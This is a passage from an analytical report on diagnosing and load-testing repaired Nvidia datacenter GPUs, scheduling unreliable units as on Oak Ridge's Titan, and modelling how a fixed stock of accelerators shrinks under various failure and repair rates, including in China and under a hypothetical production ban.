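| Power-on and voltages | Remaining shorts, wrong or missing voltages | Bench instruments, then DCGM level 1 |
| Memory patterns | Bad cells and address lines | DCGM memory tests |
| Sustained load | Weak power stages, poor cooling | DCGM power, stress and pulse tests, then hours of real work |
| Heating and cooling | Marginal solder joints | Full load alternating with a cold, switched-off unit |
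| Link bandwidth | Damaged connectors and traces | DCGM and communication tests in an eight-GPU server |
| Comparison of results | Silent data corruption | The same calculation on a known-good unit |

The voltage checks come first because a full-load test on a board with a wrong voltage could destroy the GPU. DCGM level 1 then reads the GPU's records and fails any unit with a pending or failed memory-row replacement.

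The standard memory test writes five patterns to about 75 percent of the memory by default, so the tester should raise that setting. A longer test has eleven parts but normally runs only two, for ten minutes. One skipped part fills the memory, waits a minute and checks whether any bits have changed. Running all eleven takes about seven minutes per pass on a 40 GB A100, so a workshop has little reason to leave any out.

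The default limits are also lenient for power. The sustained-power test lasts two minutes and passes a GPU that reaches 75 percent of its target, or about 524 watts for a 700-watt H100. That is just within the power limit of the PCIe adapter for H100 modules, so a module could pass on the adapter without running at full load. A proper test requires a real baseboard and a higher threshold.

The pulse test is especially useful after a power-circuit repair. It changes the load rapidly to create spikes in current, a method Nvidia's *Diagnostics* recommends for finding unstable power delivery.

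Some faults take much longer to appear. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GPUs that miscalculated only with certain number formats. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find them. In another case, the company took several days to trace a stalled job to two machines with defective computing cores. The 24-hour run at CT, the Shenzhen factory that rebuilds gaming cards, therefore looks like a sensible minimum. The unit should be fully assembled for this run, including the heat sink.

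DCGM has no test that repeatedly heats and cools the unit. A workshop could alternate half an hour at full load with half an hour switched off, which gives 20 cycles in 20 hours, and repeat the memory test both hot and just after a cold start. No one has published how many cycles are enough, and each cycle wears the joints a little.

The NVLink test needs an eight-GPU server. Cui and colleagues found that 34 percent of NVLink errors on the Delta system did not stop the job, which they attribute to the hardware detecting damaged data and resending it. A marginal link can therefore pass a test that checks only whether the data arrived. The tester should also read the error counts and compare the link's speed with that of a good module in the same slot. For PCIe, DCGM's general default accepts a single working lane, so the tester has to set the minimum to 16.

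In the last stage, ByteDance has every machine load the same model and run one training step on the same input, and the outputs must match exactly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at Meta. Meta first had to turn off several optimizations that can make healthy GPUs produce slightly different results from one run to the next. To run such a test, a workshop needs a reference unit of the same accelerator model with the same software.

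A single matching result is weak evidence that a repaired unit works correctly. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors. Three made no mistakes in one of the study's experiments, and on other servers the errors came in bursts. Some had initially passed the provider's checks and failed only after use in training. The comparison should therefore run many times, at different temperatures and with different number formats.

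### Tests that a workshop lacks

The main tool that workshops lack is Nvidia's Field Diagnostic. Its public manual, *HW Field Diag*, covers only old Tesla cards. Server builders have newer versions of the tool. Exxact's *HGX Field Diagnostic Tool Usage/Examples* includes a failed run in which the tool properly identified only two of a server's eight GPUs. A workshop with a contact at a server builder might get a copy of the tool.

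The closest substitute is an add-on to DCGM, which Nvidia describes in *Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD)*. It takes 5 or 20 minutes and supports the 80 GB A100 and H100. Besides testing calculation, memory and links, it checks how the board's voltage regulators are programmed, which matters after a workshop has replaced a controller. But at ByteDance it caught only 70 percent of silent corruption, so three in ten of a workshop's bad units would pass if they were similar.

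No single diagnostic can show that a repaired card is sound. Dell warns that DCGM can miss errors that appear only with a particular program or during a longer run. Even when a card passes the Field Diagnostic, Nvidia accepts that the test may have missed a fault and asks for evidence that the failure follows the card when it is moved. The best final test is therefore the customer's own program, especially if it triggered the original fault.

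### What a warranty or a test room proves

Northwest Repair returned the H200 with the damaged power connector without load-testing it, and the customer later said it worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines USD30,000 H200 Hopper GPU*. This is good evidence that such a repair is possible, but almost no evidence that the next one will work, because even if 95 percent of these repairs failed, one in 20 would succeed.

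The Shenzhen firm's room for 256 servers is evidence that it can test repaired GPUs properly. At 500 repaired GPUs a month, the firm could run each one for about four months with all 256 servers, or for two weeks with only 32. But it has not said how long it actually runs them.

Ensei's 90-day warranty gives the customer some protection and gives Ensei a reason to avoid early failures. But it is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because a workshop could honor such a warranty and still make a good profit even if many repairs failed. Suppose a workshop charges $5,000 and each attempt costs it $2,000. If 30 percent of units came back after every attempt, its average cost per unit would rise to only about $2,860. The customer would lose the use of the GPU each time.

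Records of earlier repairs are much more informative, but it takes many of them to prove reliability. Suppose none of a batch of 30 repaired units fails within 90 days. If each has a failure chance of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this equals 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Even if none of the 30 units fails within 90 days, the chance of failure over that period could still be as high as about 10 percent. At a constant failure rate, that would mean losing a third of the units within a year. If one of the 30 fails, the upper bound rises to about 15 percent. To bring that bound below 1 percent, the workshop would need 299 units without a failure.

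The calculation also assumes that the units fail independently and work as hard as the new customer's will. Thirty modules that spent the 90 days on a shelf provide very little evidence of reliability, and a repair may have failed even if the customer never contacted the workshop again. An owner should ask for the results of every unit the workshop accepted, including those it could not fix. Because anyone can edit a log file, the owner should also rerun the tests on delivery.

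### Training and inference

In most large training jobs the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops them all until the job restarts from its last saved state. The time lost depends on the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful work. At 100,000 GPUs they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which leaves 44 percent of the time for useful work. Restarting only the affected group of GPUs raises this to 80 percent.

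Inference servers answer requests with a trained model, and if one fails, the others can keep running and take over its requests. If the model fits on one GPU, the owner may lose only the failed GPU's work, but a model that needs eight GPUs stops when any of them fails.

A smaller owner would lose little training time to crashes from repaired units, so crashes are not the main reason to keep those units out of training. Suppose a 90-day job includes 30 repaired units, each with a 10 percent chance of failing during the job. About three will fail, and if each failure sets the job back half an hour, the job loses an hour and a half out of 2,160 hours.

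Silent corruption can do far more damage, because a wrong result from one machine enters the update that every GPU applies to the model. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. The investigations took several hours to several days. In inference, the damage is limited to the faulty server's answers. But users may not notice a wrong answer, so the owner should regularly run requests with known results.

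### Age-aware scheduling on Titan

Oak Ridge National Laboratory had to divide work between reliable and unreliable GPUs on Titan, a supercomputer with one GPU in each of its 18,688 nodes. After a replacement campaign, 9,500 GPUs were new, and the other 9,188 were old and failed about five times as often. The new GPUs were scattered through the machine, so every large job ran on a mixture of old and new.

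In *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues calculated the effect on a 4,000-node job. The last column follows from their figures if failures occur at random.

| New GPUs | Old GPUs | Average time between failures | Chance of 24 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 11 hours | 11% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 18.5 hours | 27% |
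| 4,000 | 0 | 57 hours | 66% |

Titan's scheduler chose free nodes from the top of a list for jobs of more than 16 nodes and from the bottom for smaller jobs. The list originally followed the layout of the network. The team moved the nodes with new GPUs to the top, leaving those with old GPUs at the bottom, and kept the original order within each group. The team decided against reserving the new GPUs for large jobs because this could have left nodes idle or lengthened the queue.

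In simulations based on a month of real jobs, jobs using at least a fifth of the machine received 33 percent more hours on reliable GPUs. This figure assumes that the laboratory also sent jobs that needed no GPU to the old nodes, a step it had not yet automated.

The new list took effect in July 2017. Before then, about 55 percent of the failures from uncorrectable memory errors hit the largest jobs. That share fell below 45 percent between August and November, and to 32 percent in the first three months of 2018. Changes in the mix of jobs may explain part of the drop, and the share rose again in three months in which users ran many very large jobs. The team therefore also worked out which jobs the same failures would have hit under the old list. For October 2017, the largest jobs' share would have been 69 percent instead of 43 percent. Most test applications ran about as fast as before.

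The method moves failures to jobs that lose less from them but does not prevent them. A job that needs the whole machine gains nothing, and when two large jobs ran at once in the simulation, one sometimes received no reliable GPUs.

### Placing repaired units

An owner can treat repaired accelerators like Titan's old GPUs, assigning them to large jobs last and keeping them together. Suppose eight repaired modules each have a 10 percent chance of failing within 90 days. If each is in a different server, their failures will stop an average of 0.8 servers in that time. If all eight are in one server, that server has a 57 percent chance of being stopped by a failure, and the other seven servers are unaffected.

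The test results can narrow the choice further.

| Condition of the repaired unit | Suitable work |
|---|---|
| Passed every test, newly repaired | Inference and short jobs |
| Passed every test, many months of hard use since | Large training jobs too |
| Weak or broken NVLink | Jobs that fit on one GPU |
| PCIe link with fewer lanes | Inference with a model that stays in GPU memory |
| Unstable only near full power | Inference at a lower power limit, after a full retest at that limit |
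| Wrong results in any test | None |

A unit that gives wrong results should go back to the workshop before the owner scraps it. If the processor's voltage is wrong, the workshop may be able to correct it and repeat the tests. If the voltages match those of a good module and the errors continue, the GPU package is probably at fault, and the board can supply parts for other repairs.

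## How long a fixed stock of accelerators can last

When an owner cannot get new accelerators, the stock shrinks each time a unit breaks and nobody can repair it. How fast it shrinks depends mostly on two numbers. The permanent-failure rate, *f*, is the share of working units that break each year in a way that a reset or software change does not fix. The effective repair fraction, *r*, is the share of these failures that end with a working unit back in service.

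If both numbers stay constant, an owner who starts with *N*₀ units has this many left after *t* years:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp(−*f*(1 − *r*)*t*)

Half the units are gone after ln 2 / (*f*(1 − *r*)) years. At an illustrative *f* of 9 percent, this half-life is 7.7 years with no repair, 15.4 years at *r* = 0.5 and 25.7 years at *r* = 0.7.

The repair fraction is usually lower than a workshop's success rate, because it also counts the units the workshop turns away. If a workshop accepts half of the units it receives and fixes 80 percent of those, *r* is 0.4.

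### Measured failure rates

Nine percent a year is probably much too high for a well-run data center in its first few years. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement, counting replaced GPUs separately from errors on Delta, the University of Illinois system. Staff replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. That is about 0.4 percent a year for the A100s, 0.8 percent for the H100s and 0.45 percent combined. The same GPUs logged more than 16,000 critical errors, or about 2,800 per replacement.

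Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. If failures occur at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 percent a year. The count also leaves out faulty hardware that staff replaced during an earlier test period. Water cooling keeps Delta's GPUs at about 40°C on average, and they are busy only about half the time. GPUs that run around the clock in a hot room probably fail more often.

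But old GPUs can do nearly as well. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, a model Nvidia launched in 2017, and ran it for a year. One GPU died (0.8 percent). The team had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so the result applies to GPUs that passed those tests.

Much higher figures usually come from counting something other than dead GPUs. On Meta's 32,000-GPU training job, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, which would give a failure rate near 10 percent if each interruption were counted as a dead GPU. Only 32 percent of the interruptions came from the GPU's memory, computing circuits or thermal contact. If all of those had killed a GPU, *f* would be 3.3 percent. The true rate is probably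 lower, because a GPU that replaces a bad memory row returns to service after a reset.

Maintenance records also include faults outside the accelerators. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that hardware caused only 41 percent of the repair tickets in a ByteDance cluster. Software caused 46 percent, and the building's power, cooling and other facilities caused the rest. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair, but those rates cover the whole infrastructure, not just GPUs.

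The repair trade's estimate is the hardest to reconcile with Delta's replacement rate. Reuters' sources expected a GPU to run for two to five years before needing repair. If that is an average, 20 to 50 percent of GPUs would need repair each year, at least 40 times Delta's rate. Harsher use and minor jobs such as fan repairs may each explain part of the gap.

The table applies the formula to four rates.

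| *f* per year | Basis | Half-life without repair | Left after 10 years, no repair | Left at *r* = 0.5 | Left at *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | GPUs replaced at Delta | 154 years | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | Top of Delta's statistical range | 69 years | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 3.3% | All GPU-related interruptions at Meta, counted as permanent | 21 years | 72% | 85% | 91% |
| 9% | Illustrative | 7.7 years | 41% | 64% | 76% |

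Repair makes little difference at Delta's failure rate. Fixing half the failures would save about two units in 100 over ten years, compared with 23 at a rate of 9 percent. The half-life of 154 years is not a forecast, because it assumes, against good evidence, that a 20-year-old GPU fails no more often than a two-year-old one.

### The Titan supercomputer

The closest real case of a large fixed stock is Titan, an Oak Ridge supercomputer that began operating in 2013 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. For its first two years, GPU-related problems caused a job to fail about once a week, rather than once a day as expected. Even if each failure had destroyed a GPU, Titan would have lost only about 0.3 percent of its GPUs per year. Its operators later had to take into account which GPUs were old and which were new when scheduling jobs.

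Failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015. At the peak in 2016, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, according to Zimmer and colleagues. That is 23 percent of the machine a year, and at that rate half of it would have failed in three years. The increase came about two and a half years into Titan's life, and Delta's A100 data cover only about that long, so Delta's low failure rate cannot rule out a similar problem later.

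The cause was a resistor on the module's circuit board. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* explains that the manufacturer had used a type without protection against sulfur. Silver sulfide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. This could happen even if the GPU was not working, since the resistor only needed to carry current. Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the computer's maker, Cray, did not identify the defect until late 2016.

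By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X and had not planned enough spare parts for so many failures. Oak Ridge had replaced about 8,500 GPUs by early 2017 and 9,500 by July, using modules that Nvidia found or specially made. There were not enough for the whole machine, so Nvidia chose which GPUs to replace using a model based on their age, position and exposure to heat. At the peak, the model predicted more than 90 percent of the failures.

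Zimmer and colleagues write that the faulty component could not be easily repaired, so Oak Ridge replaced whole modules. An owner without replacements would have had more reason to try a repair, because the GPU chip itself was sound and resistors are cheap. If each repair took two hours, replacing the resistor on all 18,688 modules would take about 37,000 hours, or 20 people working for a year. Taking boards from donor units would not have helped much, because they had the same resistor and had aged just as long. A shared defect is especially dangerous for a fixed stock because it both raises the failure rate and leaves the donor boards with the same fault.

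Oak Ridge later published the GPUs' service histories, which statisticians have used in several survival studies. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned set of 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing contact with the computer and 3,093 by a double-bit memory error. The other 78 percent had neither failure while under observation. A double-bit error did not always mean a GPU was dead, but repeated ones were a sign that it was failing. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) analyzes only the old GPUs, because mixing them with the newer batch could distort the results.

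Cooling made a large difference to survival. Each cabinet had three stacked cages of GPUs, with cold air entering at the bottom. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95 percent of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90 percent in the coolest positions but only a little over 60 percent in the warmest.

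Those six-year figures correspond to average losses of about 2 and 8.5 percent a year, so the illustrative 9 percent is realistic for warm GPUs with a serious defect. Because the losses came late, the annual rate in later years was higher than the average. If 95 percent of the GPUs in the warmest positions survived the first three years, about 15 percent a year were lost over the next three.

Besides losing the GPUs that died, Titan's users changed how they ran jobs. Wang and colleagues report that some people ran smaller jobs to avoid bad GPUs, while others reserved one or two spare nodes. Among jobs on 10,000 or more nodes, the share that used GPUs fell from 59 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2016, then rose to 78 percent in 2017 after most of the GPU replacements.

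### Aging, weak repairs and scarce parts

Failure rates often rise with age in other hardware too. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) reviews two large studies of disk drives. In one, covering about 100,000 drives, replacement rates rose steadily with age instead of settling after the first year. In the other, at Google, the annual failure rate rose from 1.7 percent in the first year to more than 8.6 percent in the third, although differences between drive models may explain some of the increase. Disk drives have moving parts, so GPUs may not follow the same curve. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend with age at Delta.

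If *f* starts at 1 percent and rises by 2 percentage points a year, the half-life without repair is 7.8 years, almost the same as at a constant 9 percent. Repairing half the failures extends it only to 11.3 years, compared with 15.4 years at the constant rate, because units fail more often in the added years.

Repaired units may also fail sooner than others. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which covers training on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, says that machines with earlier faults were more likely to fail again even after repair. The team kept those machines out of large training jobs. If repaired accelerators fail twice as often as the others, the half-life at *f* = 9 percent and *r* = 0.5 drops from 15.4 to 12.7 years.

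The repair fraction will probably fall over time. Workshops can keep fixing easy faults, but repairs that need a donor use up parts, and repeated heating eventually damages boards. If *r* declines evenly from 0.5 to zero over ten years, the stock's half-life at a constant 9 percent annual failure rate is 10.2 years.

| Assumptions | Half-life with repair | Half-life without repair |
|---|---|---|
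| Constant *f* of 9%, constant *r* of 0.5 | 15.4 years | 7.7 years |
| Repaired units fail twice as often | 12.7 years | 7.7 years |
| *r* falls from 0.5 to zero in ten years | 10.2 years | 7.7 years |
| *f* starts at 1% and rises 2 points a year | 11.3 years | 7.8 years |
| Rising *f* and falling *r* together | 8.9 years | 7.8 years |

In the last row, repair adds only about one year. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever repair gets harder just as failures become common. An owner who expects this can set aside donor units for parts and learn to use them while the stock is still new.

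Even an initial *r* of 0.5 may be too high for H100s, because nobody appears able to replace their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) outside a packaging plant. Meta's job had 214 interruptions from GPU faults, and 155 of them involved HBM. If permanent failures have the same mix, a workshop that fixed everything except HBM would reach an *r* of only 0.28. Another 122 interruptions came from PCIe devices, some of them GPUs. Counting all of these as repairable GPU faults raises the limit to 0.54.

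Delta's six replacements fit this pattern. Both H100s had memory faults that row replacement could not fix. The four A100s failed to start, which can have a repairable cause such as a dead voltage converter.

Repair time matters less, provided the owner has spare modules. The share of modules out for repair at any moment is roughly *f* multiplied by the repair time in years. If *f* is 9 percent and each repair takes one month, that share is 0.75 percent. But one missing module can idle the other seven in its server, so without spares the loss could reach 6 percent of capacity.

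Temporary faults also reduce the number of accelerators available. At Delta, one memory error on an H100 kept its server out of use for 19 hours while staff cleared the machine and reset it. Cui and colleagues estimate that keeping a large job available 99.9 percent of the time would require 5 percent more GPUs than the job uses.

### A closed site with 64 accelerators

A site with eight servers of eight accelerators each starts with 64 units. With no outside supplies and *f* = 9 percent, it can expect to have 41 working after five years without repair, or 51 with repair at *r* = 0.5.

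At this size, chance has a large effect on how many units survive. The 95 percent range is about 33 to 48 working units without repair and about 45 to 57 with it. The ranges overlap, so an unlucky site with a good technician could end up with fewer working units than a lucky site without one. Both ranges assume that units fail independently, and a single coolant leak or a defect like Titan's could do far more damage.

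Moving modules between servers is worth almost as much as repairing them. Without repair, the chance that all eight modules in a server survive five years is under 3 percent, so the site would probably have no full server left. Staff can fill five servers by combining the 41 surviving modules. With both repair and exchanges they can fill six, but with repair alone only one or two servers are likely to be complete.

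At Delta's rate, the site would lose only one or two accelerators in five years, with about a one in four chance of losing none. A repair bench would rarely be used, and setting aside a few spare modules at the start would be cheaper and more reliable. Cao and colleagues kept 10 percent extra GPUs, which would be about six for a site with 64. At *f* = 1 percent, six spares would have about a 95 percent chance of covering every loss over five years, if none fails in storage. At *f* = 9 percent and *r* = 0.5, the site would need about 21.

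Other server parts may run out before GPUs do. In one year, the second-hand cluster lost five of its 32 processors, two network cards and one GPU. At the same rates, a site half its size would need to replace about 12 processors, five network cards and two or three GPUs over five years. The cluster's servers were old and used, so a site with newer ones should need fewer replacements, but it would still have to plan for parts other than GPUs.

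The site also needs power supplies, fans, thermal paste and at least one spare baseboard. For board repairs, it needs a stock of power stages, capacitors and small converters that match its boards. The usual board-repair tools fit on a workbench, but keeping the equipment to replace HBM on site is impractical.

Some of the most useful preparation costs little. While the modules still work, a technician can take the reference measurements that later repairs will need. Staff should also save copies of the firmware, drivers and test software before they lose access to them.

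Repair skill is harder to store because technicians would get little practice. At *f* = 9 percent and *r* = 0.5, the site would have about 26 failures in five years, or one every ten weeks. A technician in a busy workshop might see that many in a few days. About half of the 26 units would end up dead, and the technician could use them for practice as well as for parts. The site should train at least two people, since *r* could drop to zero if its only technician left.

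Much of the daily work would not involve soldering. In the second-hand cluster, 50 of the 58 incidents needed only a reset. Monitoring can help somewhat. Sun and colleagues' software gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours for the faults it detected, but it caught only 42 percent of failures in memory-row replacement. The warning leaves enough time to move a job to another machine, but it does not save the GPU.

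### Repair capacity in China

The two Shenzhen firms that Reuters interviewed claimed a combined maximum of 700 repairs a month, or 8,400 a year. If all the repairs succeeded, they would cover the permanent failures in a stock of about 93,000 accelerators at *f* = 9 percent. A dozen firms, each repairing 500 a month, could cover 800,000 accelerators. At Delta's rate, the two firms could cover 1.9 million and the dozen could cover 16 million.

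China probably has more than 1.9 million Nvidia accelerators. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites a Reuters report of figures from the market researcher IDC, which show that Nvidia shipped 678,000 to China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025, or about 1.9 million over the two half-years. This total leaves out shipments in other periods, and restricted models such as the B200 and B300 do not appear in the data. The total may also include cards much simpler than an H100.

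| *f* | Failures a year among 1.9 million units | Share that two firms could repair | Share that a dozen firms could repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 8,600 | 98% | All |
| 3.3% | 63,000 | 13% | All |
| 9% | 171,000 | 5% | 42% |

These percentages are upper limits on *r*, and the real figure must be lower because some faults are beyond repair. They also depend on the assumption that a dozen firms work as fast as the largest known one, and there is no evidence for this. Still, the number of workshops does not look like the main constraint unless failure rates are high. The trade could also grow quickly, since one of the two firms only began repairing GPUs in 2025.

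The firms' claimed repair volume is a clue to the failure rate. They mostly repair H100s. If China had 200,000 H100s, a number chosen only for illustration, 8,400 repairs a year by just two firms would equal 4 percent of them, about nine times Delta's pooled replacement rate. Either H100s in China fail much more often than Delta's GPUs, many of the jobs are minor, or the firms exaggerate.

Estimates of China's total computing power are less useful here. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating demand. The first figure includes Western cloud services and chips made in China. H100-equivalents also measure speed rather than the number of physical chips. About three A100s match one H100, but a workshop has to repair each A100 separately.

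Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a much lower estimate, with Chinese companies owning just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That would be roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents, but the estimate excludes smuggled chips.

China's national stock is not really fixed either. Even at *f* = 9 percent, 1.9 million accelerators would have about 85,000 failures in six months, one-eighth of the number Nvidia shipped in the first half of 2026. More powerful chips have arrived since. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American license reportedly allows up to 100,000 units, although most must stay outside the mainland.

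Chinese companies have other substitutes. They have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, which cites the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs. By the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's AI-chip market had fallen to 34 percent and Huawei's had reached 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

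The fixed-stock model therefore better fits a single accelerator product, such as the H100, or an owner who cannot afford a black-market replacement.

### If production stopped worldwide

There appears to be no published estimate of how fast the world's AI computing capacity would shrink if chip production stopped. The question has some practical importance because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, considers banning all new AI chips if countries cannot monitor production and prevent smuggling.

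The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long the existing stock would last. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The table starts from 15 million and assumes no repair and no further production.

| Failure rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
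| 0.45% a year | 14.7 million | 14.3 million |
| 3.3% a year | 12.7 million | 10.8 million |
| 9% a year | 9.6 million | 6.1 million |
| 1% at first, rising 2 points a year | 11.1 million | 5.0 million |

In all four cases, most of the capacity remains after five years. A production ban would stop growth at once, but capacity would take many years to fall much, and repair would slow the decline further. Countries that wanted a faster reduction would have to deal with the chips already in use.

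The rising rate in the last row may be the most realistic, because much of the world's stock is young. Nvidia's B300 accounts for most of the company's AI revenue, and the H100 for less than 10 percent. The new chips would start to wear out at about the same time, so capacity might decline little for several years and then fall quickly.

All the rows assume that replacement power parts, fans, cables and ordinary server processors remain available. If factories stopped making those too, many working GPUs would end up in servers that no longer run.

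### Physical and economic life

Accelerators often leave service while they still work. Oak Ridge shut down Titan in August 2019, when it was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world, because its successor, Summit, was far more powerful. Titan's GPUs could have kept running, but they were no longer worth the money and maintenance effort.

Confusing the two has made GPUs seem more fragile than they are. Goedecke traces a popular claim that they last "three years at most" to an anonymous Google architect, whose remark apparently came from a paid interview for investors. Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware sound durable, and a server can stay in service after someone replaces its GPUs. But their statements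 and the data from Delta and Titan together make a physical limit of three years very unlikely.

Open-market prices drop long before most units fail. Cao and colleagues found that a 16 GB V100 that originally cost $10,000 sold for about $60 in March 2026. A 40 GB A100 had dropped from $12,000 to $1,900.

The cost of using old GPUs depends on the size of the model they run. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, Cao and colleagues calculate that V100s cost about one-sixth as much per word of output as an H100, including the purchase, over five years at Chinese electricity prices. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the V100s use so much more electricity that their running costs are about 30 times as high. Over three years, they cost 1.5 times as much in total as H100s, even though the V100s were almost free to buy. Second-hand A100s were cheapest for the larger model.

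A data center that has reached the limit of its power supply can have reason to replace working GPUs even when it can afford the electricity. Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work. By those figures, replacing A100s with B100s would get 2.5 times as much work from the same electricity.

An owner with a fixed stock does not have this option, so a GPU's economic life is much closer to its physical life. Suppose an H100 draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a year of continuous use costs about $700, while a working unit might be worth $25,000. Unless electricity is scarce, it makes sense to run the GPU until it breaks and then consider repairing it.

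A100 prices in China rose in 2026 while the same generation got cheaper elsewhere. How long A100s stay worth running there will depend largely on how soon owners can buy enough domestic chips to replace them. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, 86 percent more than a year earlier, so owners in China may retire some A100s before they fail.
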